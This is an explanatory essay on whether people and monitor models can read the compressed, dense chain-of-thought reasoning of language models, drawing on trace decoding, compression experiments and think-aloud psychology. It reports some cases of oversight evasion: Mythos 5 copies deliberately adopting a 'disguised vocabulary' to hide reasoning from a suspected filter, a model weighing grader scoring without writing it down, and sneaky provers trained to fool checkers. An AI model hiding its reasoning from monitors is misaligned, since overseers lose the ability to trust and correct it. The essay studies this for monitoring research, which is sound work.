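DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes closest to a case without these complications. Its traces are hard to read, as the first commenter would expect. The other side observes that they are still far more readable than o3's, even though R1-Zero was trained with the kind of simple recipe that should have produced o3's style. Both observations are about readability. To learn whether familiar words changed meaning in R1-Zero's traces, someone would have to track those words through successive versions of the model, as OpenAI did with "watchers" and "scoreboard".

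## Who can read compressed model reasoning?

Odd vocabulary is a problem for a monitor only if it keeps the monitor from understanding the trace. Researchers have counted odd words more often than they have tested whether readers can understand the traces, so this section begins with a published passage that anyone can try to decode.

### Decoding the card puzzle

That passage is the card-puzzle trace from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) prints a long excerpt without translating it or giving the position of the cards. The reading below is therefore an outsider's attempt, based on the rules of similar games.

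The single arrow, which stands for a move, and the three spare spaces are the easiest signs to identify. The labels t1, t2, t6 and t8 suggest columns, as in FreeCell, a solitaire game that deals the whole pack face up into eight columns. A player reaches a buried card by moving the cards on top of it to other columns or to spare spaces called cells, which hold one card each. FreeCell normally has four cells, so this game, with three, seems to be a harder version. The model calls clearing a column "digging". A reader who knows this can easily read "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL" as meaning that the eight of hearts can't go into a cell because the cells are full.

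Ordinary words are harder to interpret when the model gives them a special meaning. For example, the nine of hearts "drains" when it moves from a cell to a column. A reader can infer this meaning because the model writes that the nine drains to the ten of spades as soon as the ten is free, and the rules allow a red nine on a black ten. A reader can work out in the same way that a card's "window" is the time it spends in a cell.

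One abbreviation has an unusually good check. FreeCell players move one card at a time, but they can shift a whole run of cards by parking some of them in empty cells. If no column is empty, the limit is:

longest run a player can move = empty cells + 1

The model writes that the "cap" is 1 when three particular cards are in the cells. The formula also gives 1 when a player has no empty cells, so "cap" almost certainly means this limit.

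In the model's reasoning, "chunk" refers to one such run. The text leaves unclear whether the chunk includes the nine of spades, though this would be obvious to anyone who could see the cards. The plan is to put the chunk on the king of clubs and then the eight of hearts on the nine of spades. If the nine is the last card of the chunk, the chunk must be a queen, a jack, a ten and the nine. That makes four cards, and the number 4 appears next to "cap". But the reasoning also includes the statement that the eight has nowhere else to go until the chunk has moved, which fits better if the nine lies underneath the chunk.

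The double arrow, ⟸, which mathematicians use for "follows from", can mislead readers of the excerpt because the model uses it in two directions. Near the start, it links each step to the one that has to happen before it. The model can build up column t8 only after moving the king of clubs to t2, which requires an empty t2, and so on back to t1. Later, the arrow joins nearly the same steps in the opposite order, beginning with t1. Both uses could loosely mean "because of", but a reader who had learned from the first chain that the arrow leads back in time would read the second one backwards. A careful reader can catch this mistake only because the model happens to describe the same steps twice.

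A reader who knows these signs can follow the argument in outline. The model works out which cards have to be in cells at the same time and counts four cards but only three cells. It tries to shorten the time one card spends in a cell, then tries the same with another. It writes out a timeline in which the third step fills the last cell and the fourth step needs one more. It swaps two steps and runs out of cells again. It marks the dead ends with skulls, and after one of them it writes "verdammt", German for "damn".

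So the passage is much more readable than it looks. A reader who knows FreeCell can identify most of the signs, recover many of the statements and see why the model rejected each order of play. To check whether the model was right to reject them, the reader would need the starting position, from which a short program could replay every move. As with Ramanujan's theorems, someone could then check the content without knowing how the writer arrived at it.

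The full trace would help too. According to Anthropic, the model's text on this puzzle starts out understandable and gradually becomes incomprehensible. Someone who read from the beginning might first see "drains" and "chunk" among whole sentences. In the tangram experiments, strangers did considerably better when they saw a group's descriptions in order, and the same approach might work here.

### How often Mythos 5 writes like this

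Anthropic calls the passage an extreme example. It found illegible reasoning in long attempts, in only a few of the model's training environments. The card puzzle had the worst and most frequent cases. Near the end of training, most attempts with long reasoning became incomprehensible. The model usually returned to more normal prose shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as generally somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and telegraphic phrasing, but only rarely almost completely illegible. People who tried the model before its release also complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow in places, so the density may not be limited to its reasoning.

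In tests such as SHADE-Arena, a model pursues a secret task alongside its official one while a monitor looks for signs of the secret task. Despite its denser style, Mythos 5 was generally worse than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. The two models differ in many other ways, though, and the result may not apply to the rare passages that are nearly illegible.

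In one incident, some copies of Mythos 5 set out to make their reasoning hard to read. Several copies were working on maths problems in the same folder and kept shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This is closer to Newton's anagram than to an engineer's shorthand, because the purpose was to prevent a reader from understanding. A monitor that found the decision in the trace could at least treat the words that followed as unreliable.

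In Anthropic's review, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 summarized several hundred thousand transcripts sampled from training and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts, and found little sign of deception and no clear sign of unexpected goals. For the illegible passages, the reliability of that finding depends on how well the two models understood them.

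### Scoring traces with an AI judge

Arun Jose's study of 14 models, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), also used a model to read the reasoning. Jose took difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond set and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each trace for illegibility, with 1 meaning clear and scores above 5 meaning difficult to monitor.

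Ten of the 14 were reasoning models, including six versions of Claude. The other four reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible traces, but their final answers were always legible. DeepSeek V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning caused the illegibility. Traces became less legible towards the end. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose allowed for the greater length of those traces.

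Jose then tested whether the illegible text was useful to a model. He cut each trace from QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, at the point where its illegibility score reached 6. When QwQ had to answer from the remaining text, its incorrect answers rose by 36%.

This result could mean that the strange text helped the model, but the cut also removed any sound reasoning that came later. If a trace read "17 × 12 is 204, marinade marinade, add 36, parted, 240", cutting it at the first "marinade" would lose the answer even if the odd words were useless. Deleting only the odd words would be a fairer test.

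Jose's other test avoids this problem. QwQ answered each question 100 times, and he compared its more and less legible attempts at the same question. If strange text were a better medium for reasoning than English, the less legible attempts should have succeeded more often. They did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation between legibility and success was close to zero (0.061), so the illegible text gave QwQ no general advantage over plain language.

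### Was it the model or the host?

R1 and QwQ are open models, so any company can run them for customers, and a company that sets one up badly can corrupt its output. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) suspected that this had happened in Jose's study. R1's gibberish there looked like words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, unlike the odd terms that o3 uses repeatedly. The blogger had seen badly configured copies of R1 produce such text in both their answers and their traces.

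To check, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again on R1 with a different hosting company, Novita, in place of Targon. The comparison covers 100 questions with three attempts at each:

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (the rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces that scored 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
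| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(Jose's paper puts the share of highly illegible traces at 29.4%, a figure that the blogger could not reproduce from the published data.)

Novita's copy of R1 also answered more questions correctly than Targon's. A damaged or simplified copy should do worse, so this suggests that Novita wasn't running one that happened to write neatly while Targon ran the real R1. The gap was widest on the questions for which Targon's traces had been least legible, where Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. As far as the blogger could tell, both companies had reduced the numerical precision of the model's weights to the same degree, so that would not explain the difference.

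Jose found this convincing and accepted that badly configured hosting had contaminated his results and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested how well each company's copy performed instead of trusting its label. He still found the two QwQ tests interesting and thought hosting had probably affected QwQ less, though he wasn't confident of that.

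He also disputed one inference from the rerun, arguing that illegible reasoning might help a model reach an answer even if legible reasoning would have helped more. Any text that a model can use better than a monitor can read it would be a concern for monitoring. The blogger agreed, having meant only that the gibberish was no better than a readable trace. The blogger suspected that it was no better than stopping early either, but had not tested this.

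The judge, GPT-4o, also made errors. Jose had heard from other readers that it sometimes gave high illegibility scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. In the rerun, no trace scored above 5, and for one of the three that scored 5, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned chemical notation that might confuse people who didn't know it, though a chemist would not call it illegible. The April 2026 post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and limits to what AI judges can detect.

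The rerun leaves little reason to think that a properly configured R1 writes gibberish on these questions, though it is still unclear whether QwQ does. Even if Jose's original results had held up, they would have been little evidence about compression. One commenter on the rerun insisted that such random-looking text has a structure people could learn, but did not decode any of it. The two scores that Emmons and colleagues use would help distinguish hard-to-read reasoning from random words. The card-puzzle trace would probably score low for legibility but much higher for coverage, because it seems to write out each step. Random words would score low on both.

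### Text that models compress for other models

Researchers can test whether a reader can expand dense text only if they know what the text was supposed to mean. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore had models compress ordinary documents, such as stories and meeting records, not reasoning traces. They told the models to use as few tokens as possible, keep every detail, mix languages and symbols freely, and write for another model that had no codebook. They call the result BabelTele. They then asked models questions about the documents and compared answers based on the compressed text with answers based on the original.

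In one example, a model that was allowed to write as strangely as it liked borrowed heavily from human shorthand. It condensed a long judgment by a Chinese court in a dispute over the sale of a flat. It used π and Δ for the two sides and K for the contract, the signs American law students use in their notes for plaintiff, defendant and contract. A small picture of a house stood for the flat. The model wrote in Chinese that the court dismisses the appeal and upholds the original judgment. An American lawyer who reads Chinese could probably follow a good deal of the page, though it looks bizarre.

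BabelTele is nevertheless far from ordinary prose. Zhu and colleagues measured how well several language models could predict it. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the original passages had an average perplexity of 9.6, meaning that the model was about as uncertain of each token as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely ones. For BabelTele the figure was 177. In Shannon's terms:

log₂(9.6) ≈ 3.3 bits per token, and log₂(177) ≈ 7.5 bits per token

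Text that has lost most of its redundancy should score high on this measure, but so should random words. Only a reading test can show whether the meaning has survived.

Zhu and colleagues gave such a test to people and to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. It had ten long passages with three questions each, and guessing would score 25%. The people were university students paid to fill in questionnaires. They answered less accurately when they read BabelTele instead of the original, and they rated it harder to read. Gemini's accuracy stayed high.

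This is weak evidence about what people could achieve. Zhu and colleagues do not say how many students took part, and they did not test whether practice or a reference source would have helped, as Google Search helped lay readers understand clinical notes. Gemini had also written the compressed passages itself, which may have given it an advantage over the students.

### Do models read their own shorthand best?

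A larger experiment removed Gemini's advantage by having six models compress the same material and read one another's versions. On 214 questions about long passages, all six scored between 93% and 97% with the original text. With BabelTele, their accuracy depended strongly on which model had written it:

| Model that compressed the text | Accuracy when it read its own version | Accuracy of the other five models |
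|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94% | 87–93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 89–94% |
| Gemini | 88% | 79–84% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 78–88% |
| Qwen | 74% | 72–86% |
| Kimi | 69% | 70–77% |

Only Claude and Gemini were the best readers of their own text. If each model had a private code, all of them should have been, as people were with their own descriptions of colours. Kimi was the worst reader of its own text, and Gemini understood DeepSeek's and Qwen's versions better than those models did. The most likely reason is that the weaker writers left out details needed to answer the questions, which no reader could recover. Different models also learn from much the same human writing, so they know many of the same abbreviations.

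Some of the differences between writers come from how much they compressed the text. On a separate set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about three-quarters of the text and Gemini more than 95%. But the amount of compression can't explain all of the differences, because Qwen and Kimi compressed those documents less than Gemini did, yet other models generally had more trouble with their versions of the passages in the table than with Gemini's.

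Recovery also took more reasoning. DeepSeek wrote an average of 473 tokens of reasoning before answering from an original passage and 2,493 before answering from Kimi's version. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a reader reasons for longer when the evidence it needs is missing or harder to find. Ordinary summaries also led to longer reasoning, so the effect isn't specific to strange text.

An ordinary summary can also work nearly as well as BabelTele. In one test, models answered questions about long conversations from stored notes. Accuracy was 64.8% with the full conversations, 62.5% with BabelTele and 61.1% with summaries of about the same token length. In other tests BabelTele had a clearer lead, especially when the researchers compressed the text very heavily.

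These results support the optimistic view of compression. Models can write dense, strange-looking text that unrelated models understand well without being trained on it. But the models writing BabelTele were told to make their text understandable to another reader, so it is more like a telegram than a private notebook. They were also compressing a finished document. A model working on a hard problem has no such document, and rewarding it for right answers doesn't train it to make its notes clear to another model. These experiments also don't show whether an outside reader could detect a new meaning if training had given one to "scoreboard".

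The questions tested only whether a reader could recover what a document states, not the reasoning that led from one statement to the next. Zhu and colleagues could also check every answer against the original document, whereas a monitor reading a trace has no original to consult.

Monitors also have to be affordable, so developers may well use small models to watch large ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore argue that strong models should write traces that weaker ones can understand. Size mattered less than one might expect in the BabelTele experiments. When five Qwen models of different sizes read Gemini's compressed text, their accuracy fell by between 11 and 15 percentage points, and a model with 27 billion parameters lost less than one with 397 billion. But decoding a document may be easier for a small model than judging an argument, which is the skill a monitor needs most.

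### Impressions, and reasons that never reach the page

Direct evidence from people who read real traces is scarce. Bhambri and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether traces were interpretable. Ratings like these show whether readers feel able to follow a text, which can differ from whether they understand it. Semantic drift would produce that difference, because people who misread a sentence without noticing would still rate it highly. A better test would ask readers what a trace means and check their answers against something outside the trace, such as the moves of a card game.

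A trace can also become harder to monitor without becoming denser. Redwood Research pointed out in September 2026 that monitors have trouble with GPT-6 Astra's traces. This might be because the traces are compressed or because the model never writes down some of its reasoning. A good translation into full sentences should restore most of the monitor's performance if compression is the cause, but it wouldn't help with unwritten reasoning.

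Such omissions occur in Mythos 5. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that it sometimes considers how a grader will score its work. The model almost never writes this in its trace, so even a reader who understood the whole trace would rarely find it there.

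## What does it cost to make private reasoning readable?

Developers can train a model to write more readable traces, or have another model expand the dense ones afterwards. Psychologists who studied how people solve problems faced a similar choice. They could ask people to talk while working, but the request might change how people thought.

### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the effect of verbalizing on thinking depends on what the researcher asks for. They distinguished three levels of verbalization. At Level 1, people say words that are already in their minds, such as a phone number they are repeating to themselves. At Level 2, they put into words something they had in mind in another form, such as an image. At Level 3, they have to do extra work, such as giving reasons they would not otherwise have thought about.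 Ericsson and Simon predicted that only Level 3 would change the thinking.

*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head, who might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". A listener who knows the problem can fill in the rest. Four sixes are 24, which leaves a 2 to carry. Four threes are 12, and the 2 makes 14, so the first part is 144. Then 20 × 36 is 720, and the total is 864. A listener who doesn't know the problem has only "carry the 2" to rule out 12 × 72, which would also fit "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty".

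To explain the same calculation to someone else, the person would have to say what each number refers to, notice what might confuse the listener and correct any slips. Ericsson and Simon think this pushes people towards more orderly methods, which are easier to explain. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 silently might see that both numbers are 6 away from 30 and work out 30² − 6² = 900 − 36. Asked to explain as they went, they might use the school method instead. Their explanation would then be clear and correct, but it would describe reasoning they used only because they had to explain it.

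People are so used to explaining themselves that researchers who want only their raw thoughts have to train them out of it with warm-up exercises. The resulting fragments are much like inner speech as Vygotsky described it. People rarely finish their sentences or correct their mistakes.

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who talked while they worked with people who worked in silence.

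| What the researchers asked for | Performance compared with silence | Time compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts as they came | No detectable difference (r = −0.03) | Longer |
| Descriptions or explanations of the thoughts | Better | Longer |

r is a correlation, and zero would mean talking made no difference. Ericsson was testing his own prediction, but the result is about as close to zero as anyone could expect.

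In ten tests of travel, property and restaurant websites by the usability research company MeasuringU, people who thought aloud took about 20% longer than those who worked silently. They completed 78% of the tasks, against 82% for the silent group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Booking a flight is very different from solving a puzzle, so the 20% is only a rough guide.

The pattern has exceptions. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe a study in which older adults scored an average of 11 IQ points higher on a test of abstract puzzles when they thought aloud. Younger adults didn't improve, nor did performance on three other tasks, and nobody knows why. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* discusses how thinking aloud can make people worse at problems that require sudden insight, perhaps because it keeps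 their attention on the features that are easiest to talk about. Researchers have not always been able to reproduce this effect.

People can usually provide a record of their own thinking without disturbing it, but the record is fragmentary and incomplete. Unchanged performance shows that talking did no harm, but it doesn't show that the record is complete, because someone who left out half their thoughts could score just as well. To interpret the fragments, Ericsson and Simon first work out the ways a person could do the task, then see which of them the words fit. An outsider has to read the card-puzzle trace in roughly the same way.

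Asking the author afterwards fills some gaps better than others. The person who said "one forty four" can probably say that it was 4 × 36, but answers about motives are less reliable. Ericsson and Simon cite research in which people explaining their past behaviour were no better than onlookers at identifying what had influenced it. Even an author who can explain what a note states may therefore have to guess at the reasoning behind it.

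### Keeping a model to one language

A person who thinks aloud can also keep thinking silently, but a model working on a hard problem has to reason through the text it writes. A rule about how the model writes therefore also constrains how it reasons, so one might expect a readability requirement to hinder a model more than a person.

DeepSeek gave R1 an extra reward for keeping its reasoning in one language, then tested the effect of that reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the smaller model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward left maths performance comparable but made coding performance slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read.

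*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the full-sized R1 still switched languages despite the reward, and questioned whether developers should want to stop it. When the researchers forced models to reason in Latin or Chinese characters, the models did significantly better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In *Think Natively* (2025), developers rewarded a small model for replying in the language of the question. When they removed that reward, the model's accuracy rose, but it answered every question in English.

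These results suggest that much of the cost comes from making a model reason in a language other than its strongest. If a model reasons in English to answer a Hindi question, a monitor who reads English can follow the whole trace. The person who asked might want to read it in Hindi, but they could use a translation, which wouldn't interfere with the reasoning.

A reward for consistent language also doesn't prevent semantic drift. If a model uses "kettle" to mean a stored result, the trace is still in English, so the model gets the full reward.

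### Training a model for a reader

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI project to train models to write solutions that a weaker reader could check, a harder goal than consistent language. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The researchers rewarded a "helpful" prover for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for writing wrong ones that it accepted. They repeated the process so that each new verifier could learn from the latest misleading solutions.

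Training includes a sneaky prover because a verifier that sees only honest attempts may come to accept anything that sounds confident. During training, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful prover got more problems right. A model trained only for right answers might still have improved more, so training for legibility may sacrifice some accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues also had people judge the solutions in limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Text that a small model can check is apparently easier for people to check too, but text that fools a small model also fools people.

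In 2024, people checked the solution itself. Reasoning models now keep their working in a separate trace, which a monitor reads to look for things the model might hide. A reward for a convincing trace could teach a model to leave out whatever looks suspicious. For this reason, when OpenAI later exposed traces to graders, it treated the exposure as an accident and investigated the damage. Prover-verifier training therefore looks safer for the answers a model gives people than for the traces monitors depend on.

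Later work has looked for a reward that makes traces more readable by making them more useful. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trained models to write traces containing the reasoning that actually led to their answers, which the paper calls faithfulness. Another model then rated the traces for legibility, using the prompt by Emmons and colleagues. Training for faithfulness alone raised the average rating by 1.5 points over the original model, while training for correct answers alone lowered it by 2.1. The paper's method, which trains for both, had an average rating of 94.1.

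The direction of the effect fits the worry about outcome-based training, but the effect is small. Every version scored above 90, which means even the least legible traces were rated easy to follow, though only by a model and not by people.

### Copying people's notes

Other researchers instead accept that models should write less and try to make them do it the way people do. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, point out that people working on a problem jot down only what they need. They asked models to think step by step but use at most five words per step, and showed them a few examples written by hand.

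One of their problems concerns Jason, who had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and now has 12. How many did he give away? A model that reasons in full prose takes six numbered steps. It states how many Jason had, states how many he has left, explains that the difference is the number he gave away, sets up the subtraction in words, puts in the numbers and works it out. The draft is one line:

20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8

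Anyone who has read the question can follow this line. It never defines x, but the question asks for only one unknown number, so the reader already knows what x stands for.

The draft would be less helpful if the model had made a mistake, such as writing "20 + 12 = 32". A reader could see the mistake but not its cause. Full prose might show that the model thought Denny had given lollipops to Jason, or that it thought the question asked for a total. That difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to mark the answer, but it does to a monitor trying to find out why the model went wrong.

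The readability of such drafts could be measured with Sullivan and Koller's guessing test, which uses partial traces without the question. In one of their examples, the trace gives the cost of some tickets as $36 and breaks off partway through the calculation of Sam's change, at "50 −". The lollipop draft would pass this test easily, since anyone can finish "x = 20 − 12", but the reader would have no idea that the numbers referred to lollipops. Passing the test therefore shows that a reader can continue the calculation, but not that they know what it is about.

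On a standard set of school maths problems, drafts saved a great deal of text and lost some accuracy:

| | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 1 | 64.6% | 1 |
| Draft | 91.1% | 44 | 91.4% | 40 |
| Full prose | 95.4% | 205 | 95.8% | 190 |

The loss of about four percentage points roughly doubled the number of mistakes each model made. Other tasks showed little or no loss. With drafts, GPT-4o did about two points worse on questions about dates, but Claude did nearly three points better. Both models tracked a series of coin flips perfectly with either method, and both did slightly better on questions about sport with drafts. Claude used 14 tokens instead of 189 on the sport questions, the largest saving Xu and colleagues found.

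The method depended heavily on the handwritten examples. Without them, Claude solved 65.5% of the maths problems with drafts, only slightly more than the 61.9% it solved with no working and far fewer than the 90.4% it solved with full prose. Small models also struggled even with examples, and one with 3 billion parameters fell from 59.1% with full prose to 43.1% with drafts. Xu and colleagues suspect that models had seen little writing of this kind in training, which is plausible because people publish their solutions and throw away their scrap paper. But this explanation is somewhat at odds with the idea that models pick up shorthand from human notes, as DeepSeek V3.2 seems to have done, though V3.2 is a later model trained with much more reinforcement learning.

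Aytes, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Sketch-of-Thought*, tried to copy human notes more closely by using three styles for different kinds of problems. A small program chooses the style based on the question. For arithmetic, the model writes equations. For general knowledge, it writes chains of ideas, such as "#Seoul → #South Korea → Won" for a question about the currency used in Seoul. The first arrow means "is in" and the second means "uses the currency", but a reader hardly notices the difference because the facts are so familiar.

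The third style, Expert Lexicons, imitates the abbreviations that specialists use. The example is a question about a patient with STEMI, a type of heart attack, who is allergic to aspirin and receives a treatment called MONA. The model writes that MONA stands for morphine, oxygen, nitrates and aspirin, adds "Aspirin ∈ MONA" (aspirin is part of MONA) and answers that the patient is at risk. This is easier to follow than most doctors' notes because it spells out the abbreviation that the answer depends on. It leaves out the step from the allergy to the danger, which readers can easily supply.

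Aytes and colleagues compared the methods on seven models and 15 sets of questions, and included Chain of Draft:

| Method | Average tokens | Correct, all questions | Correct, specialized questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prose | 228 | 79.1% | 67.7% |
| Full prose with a 45-word limit | 72 | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Chain of Draft | 55 | 74.4% | 61.1% |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 60 | 78.0% | 66.4% |

Sketches and drafts are almost the same length, so the style of the notes seems to matter as well as the amount. The contrast was sharpest for GPT-4o on the specialized, largely medical questions, where it got 75.2% right with full prose, 72.4% with sketches and 46.3% with drafts. The comparison may be a little unfair to Chain of Draft, because a model wrote its examples here, whereas Xu and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

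Neither team tested its notes on human readers. Both measured accuracy and token use, and Xu and colleagues also measured speed. Aytes and colleagues describe their sketches as interpretable, but advise caution in medicine and law, where people may need to see every step. Experts use the most shorthand in those same fields. *SketchThinker-R1* (2026), which trains a similar style into models that also handle images, likewise presents its shorter reasoning as easier to follow and illustrates this with selected cases.

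The claim could well be true of these examples, since they use ordinary words, school algebra and textbook abbreviations. It is less certain for harder problems. Roytburg and colleagues warn that a trace can read smoothly from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in. The lollipop problem is easy enough that readers don't need a skipped step written out. All these figures come from models of 2024 or earlier and from problems that take a few lines to solve, while today's reasoning models may write thousands of tokens on one question.

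### Shorthand with a codebook

The 2026 paper *Shorthand for Thought* separates the predictable phrases in a trace from its problem-specific content and shortens only the phrases, which avoids most of this uncertainty. A model that writes "Let me reconsider" uses a token for each word, although the end of the phrase is easy to guess from the beginning. Zhao and colleagues collected traces from a model, used a program to find strings of tokens that often occurred together, and kept the 250 most common ones that looked like phrases. They turned each one into a single new token, called a supertoken, and trained the model further to use it.

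Every supertoken stands for one fixed phrase, so software can turn it back into words before anyone reads it. The reader sees a complete, grammatical trace and needs no special knowledge.

Traces became only 8.1% shorter on average across three models and five sets of maths problems. The phrases covered only about 15% of the tokens in the traces that Zhao and colleagues analysed, which leaves limited room for improvement. Reported reductions from methods that delete or rewrite steps range from 20% to 73%, but mostly for short traces. Other researchers found that one of these methods reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on long traces.

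Whether supertokens themselves reduce accuracy is mostly undecided. Zhao and colleagues checked whether accuracy stayed within two percentage points in each of 15 combinations of model and test. It did in three and clearly fell in one, from 78.1% to 74.8%. The other 11 results were too uncertain to show either outcome, mainly because some of the tests have only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

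A codebook like this provides only the first level of recovery, which is identifying the signs. If further training led a model to use its token for "let me verify" whenever it was about to guess, the software would still print "let me verify".

### Whose reasoning the reader gets

Shorthand is easy to read when the reader already has the information the writer left out. That information is in the question for the lollipop example, in a textbook for MONA, and in a list of 250 phrases for the supertokens. The writer doesn't have to do any new thinking for the reader in these cases.

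The same goes for having a second model expand a draft afterwards, and the saving in tokens can survive it. Suppose GPT-4o writes 44-token drafts, and a monitor asks for a full version of one in ten at the price of ordinary prose:

44 + 0.1 × 205 ≈ 65 tokens per problem

That is less than a third of the 205 tokens needed to write everything out. Drafts would still use fewer tokens overall until the monitor expanded nearly four in five of them. The loss of accuracy would remain, as would the risk that the second model fills a gap with a sensible step that the first one never took. Someone can at least check the expanded version against the original draft, which still exists.

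Having to explain reasoning while doing it changes the reasoning if the explanation requires something the task does not. A person multiplying 24 by 36 may drop a quick method for one that is easier to describe, and a model rewarded for pleasing a reader may do much the same. The change can be an improvement, since people solve problems better when they explain themselves, and Ericsson and Simon recommend such explanations for teaching. They are less useful to a monitor, who wants to know how the model reasons when it isn't writing for anyone.
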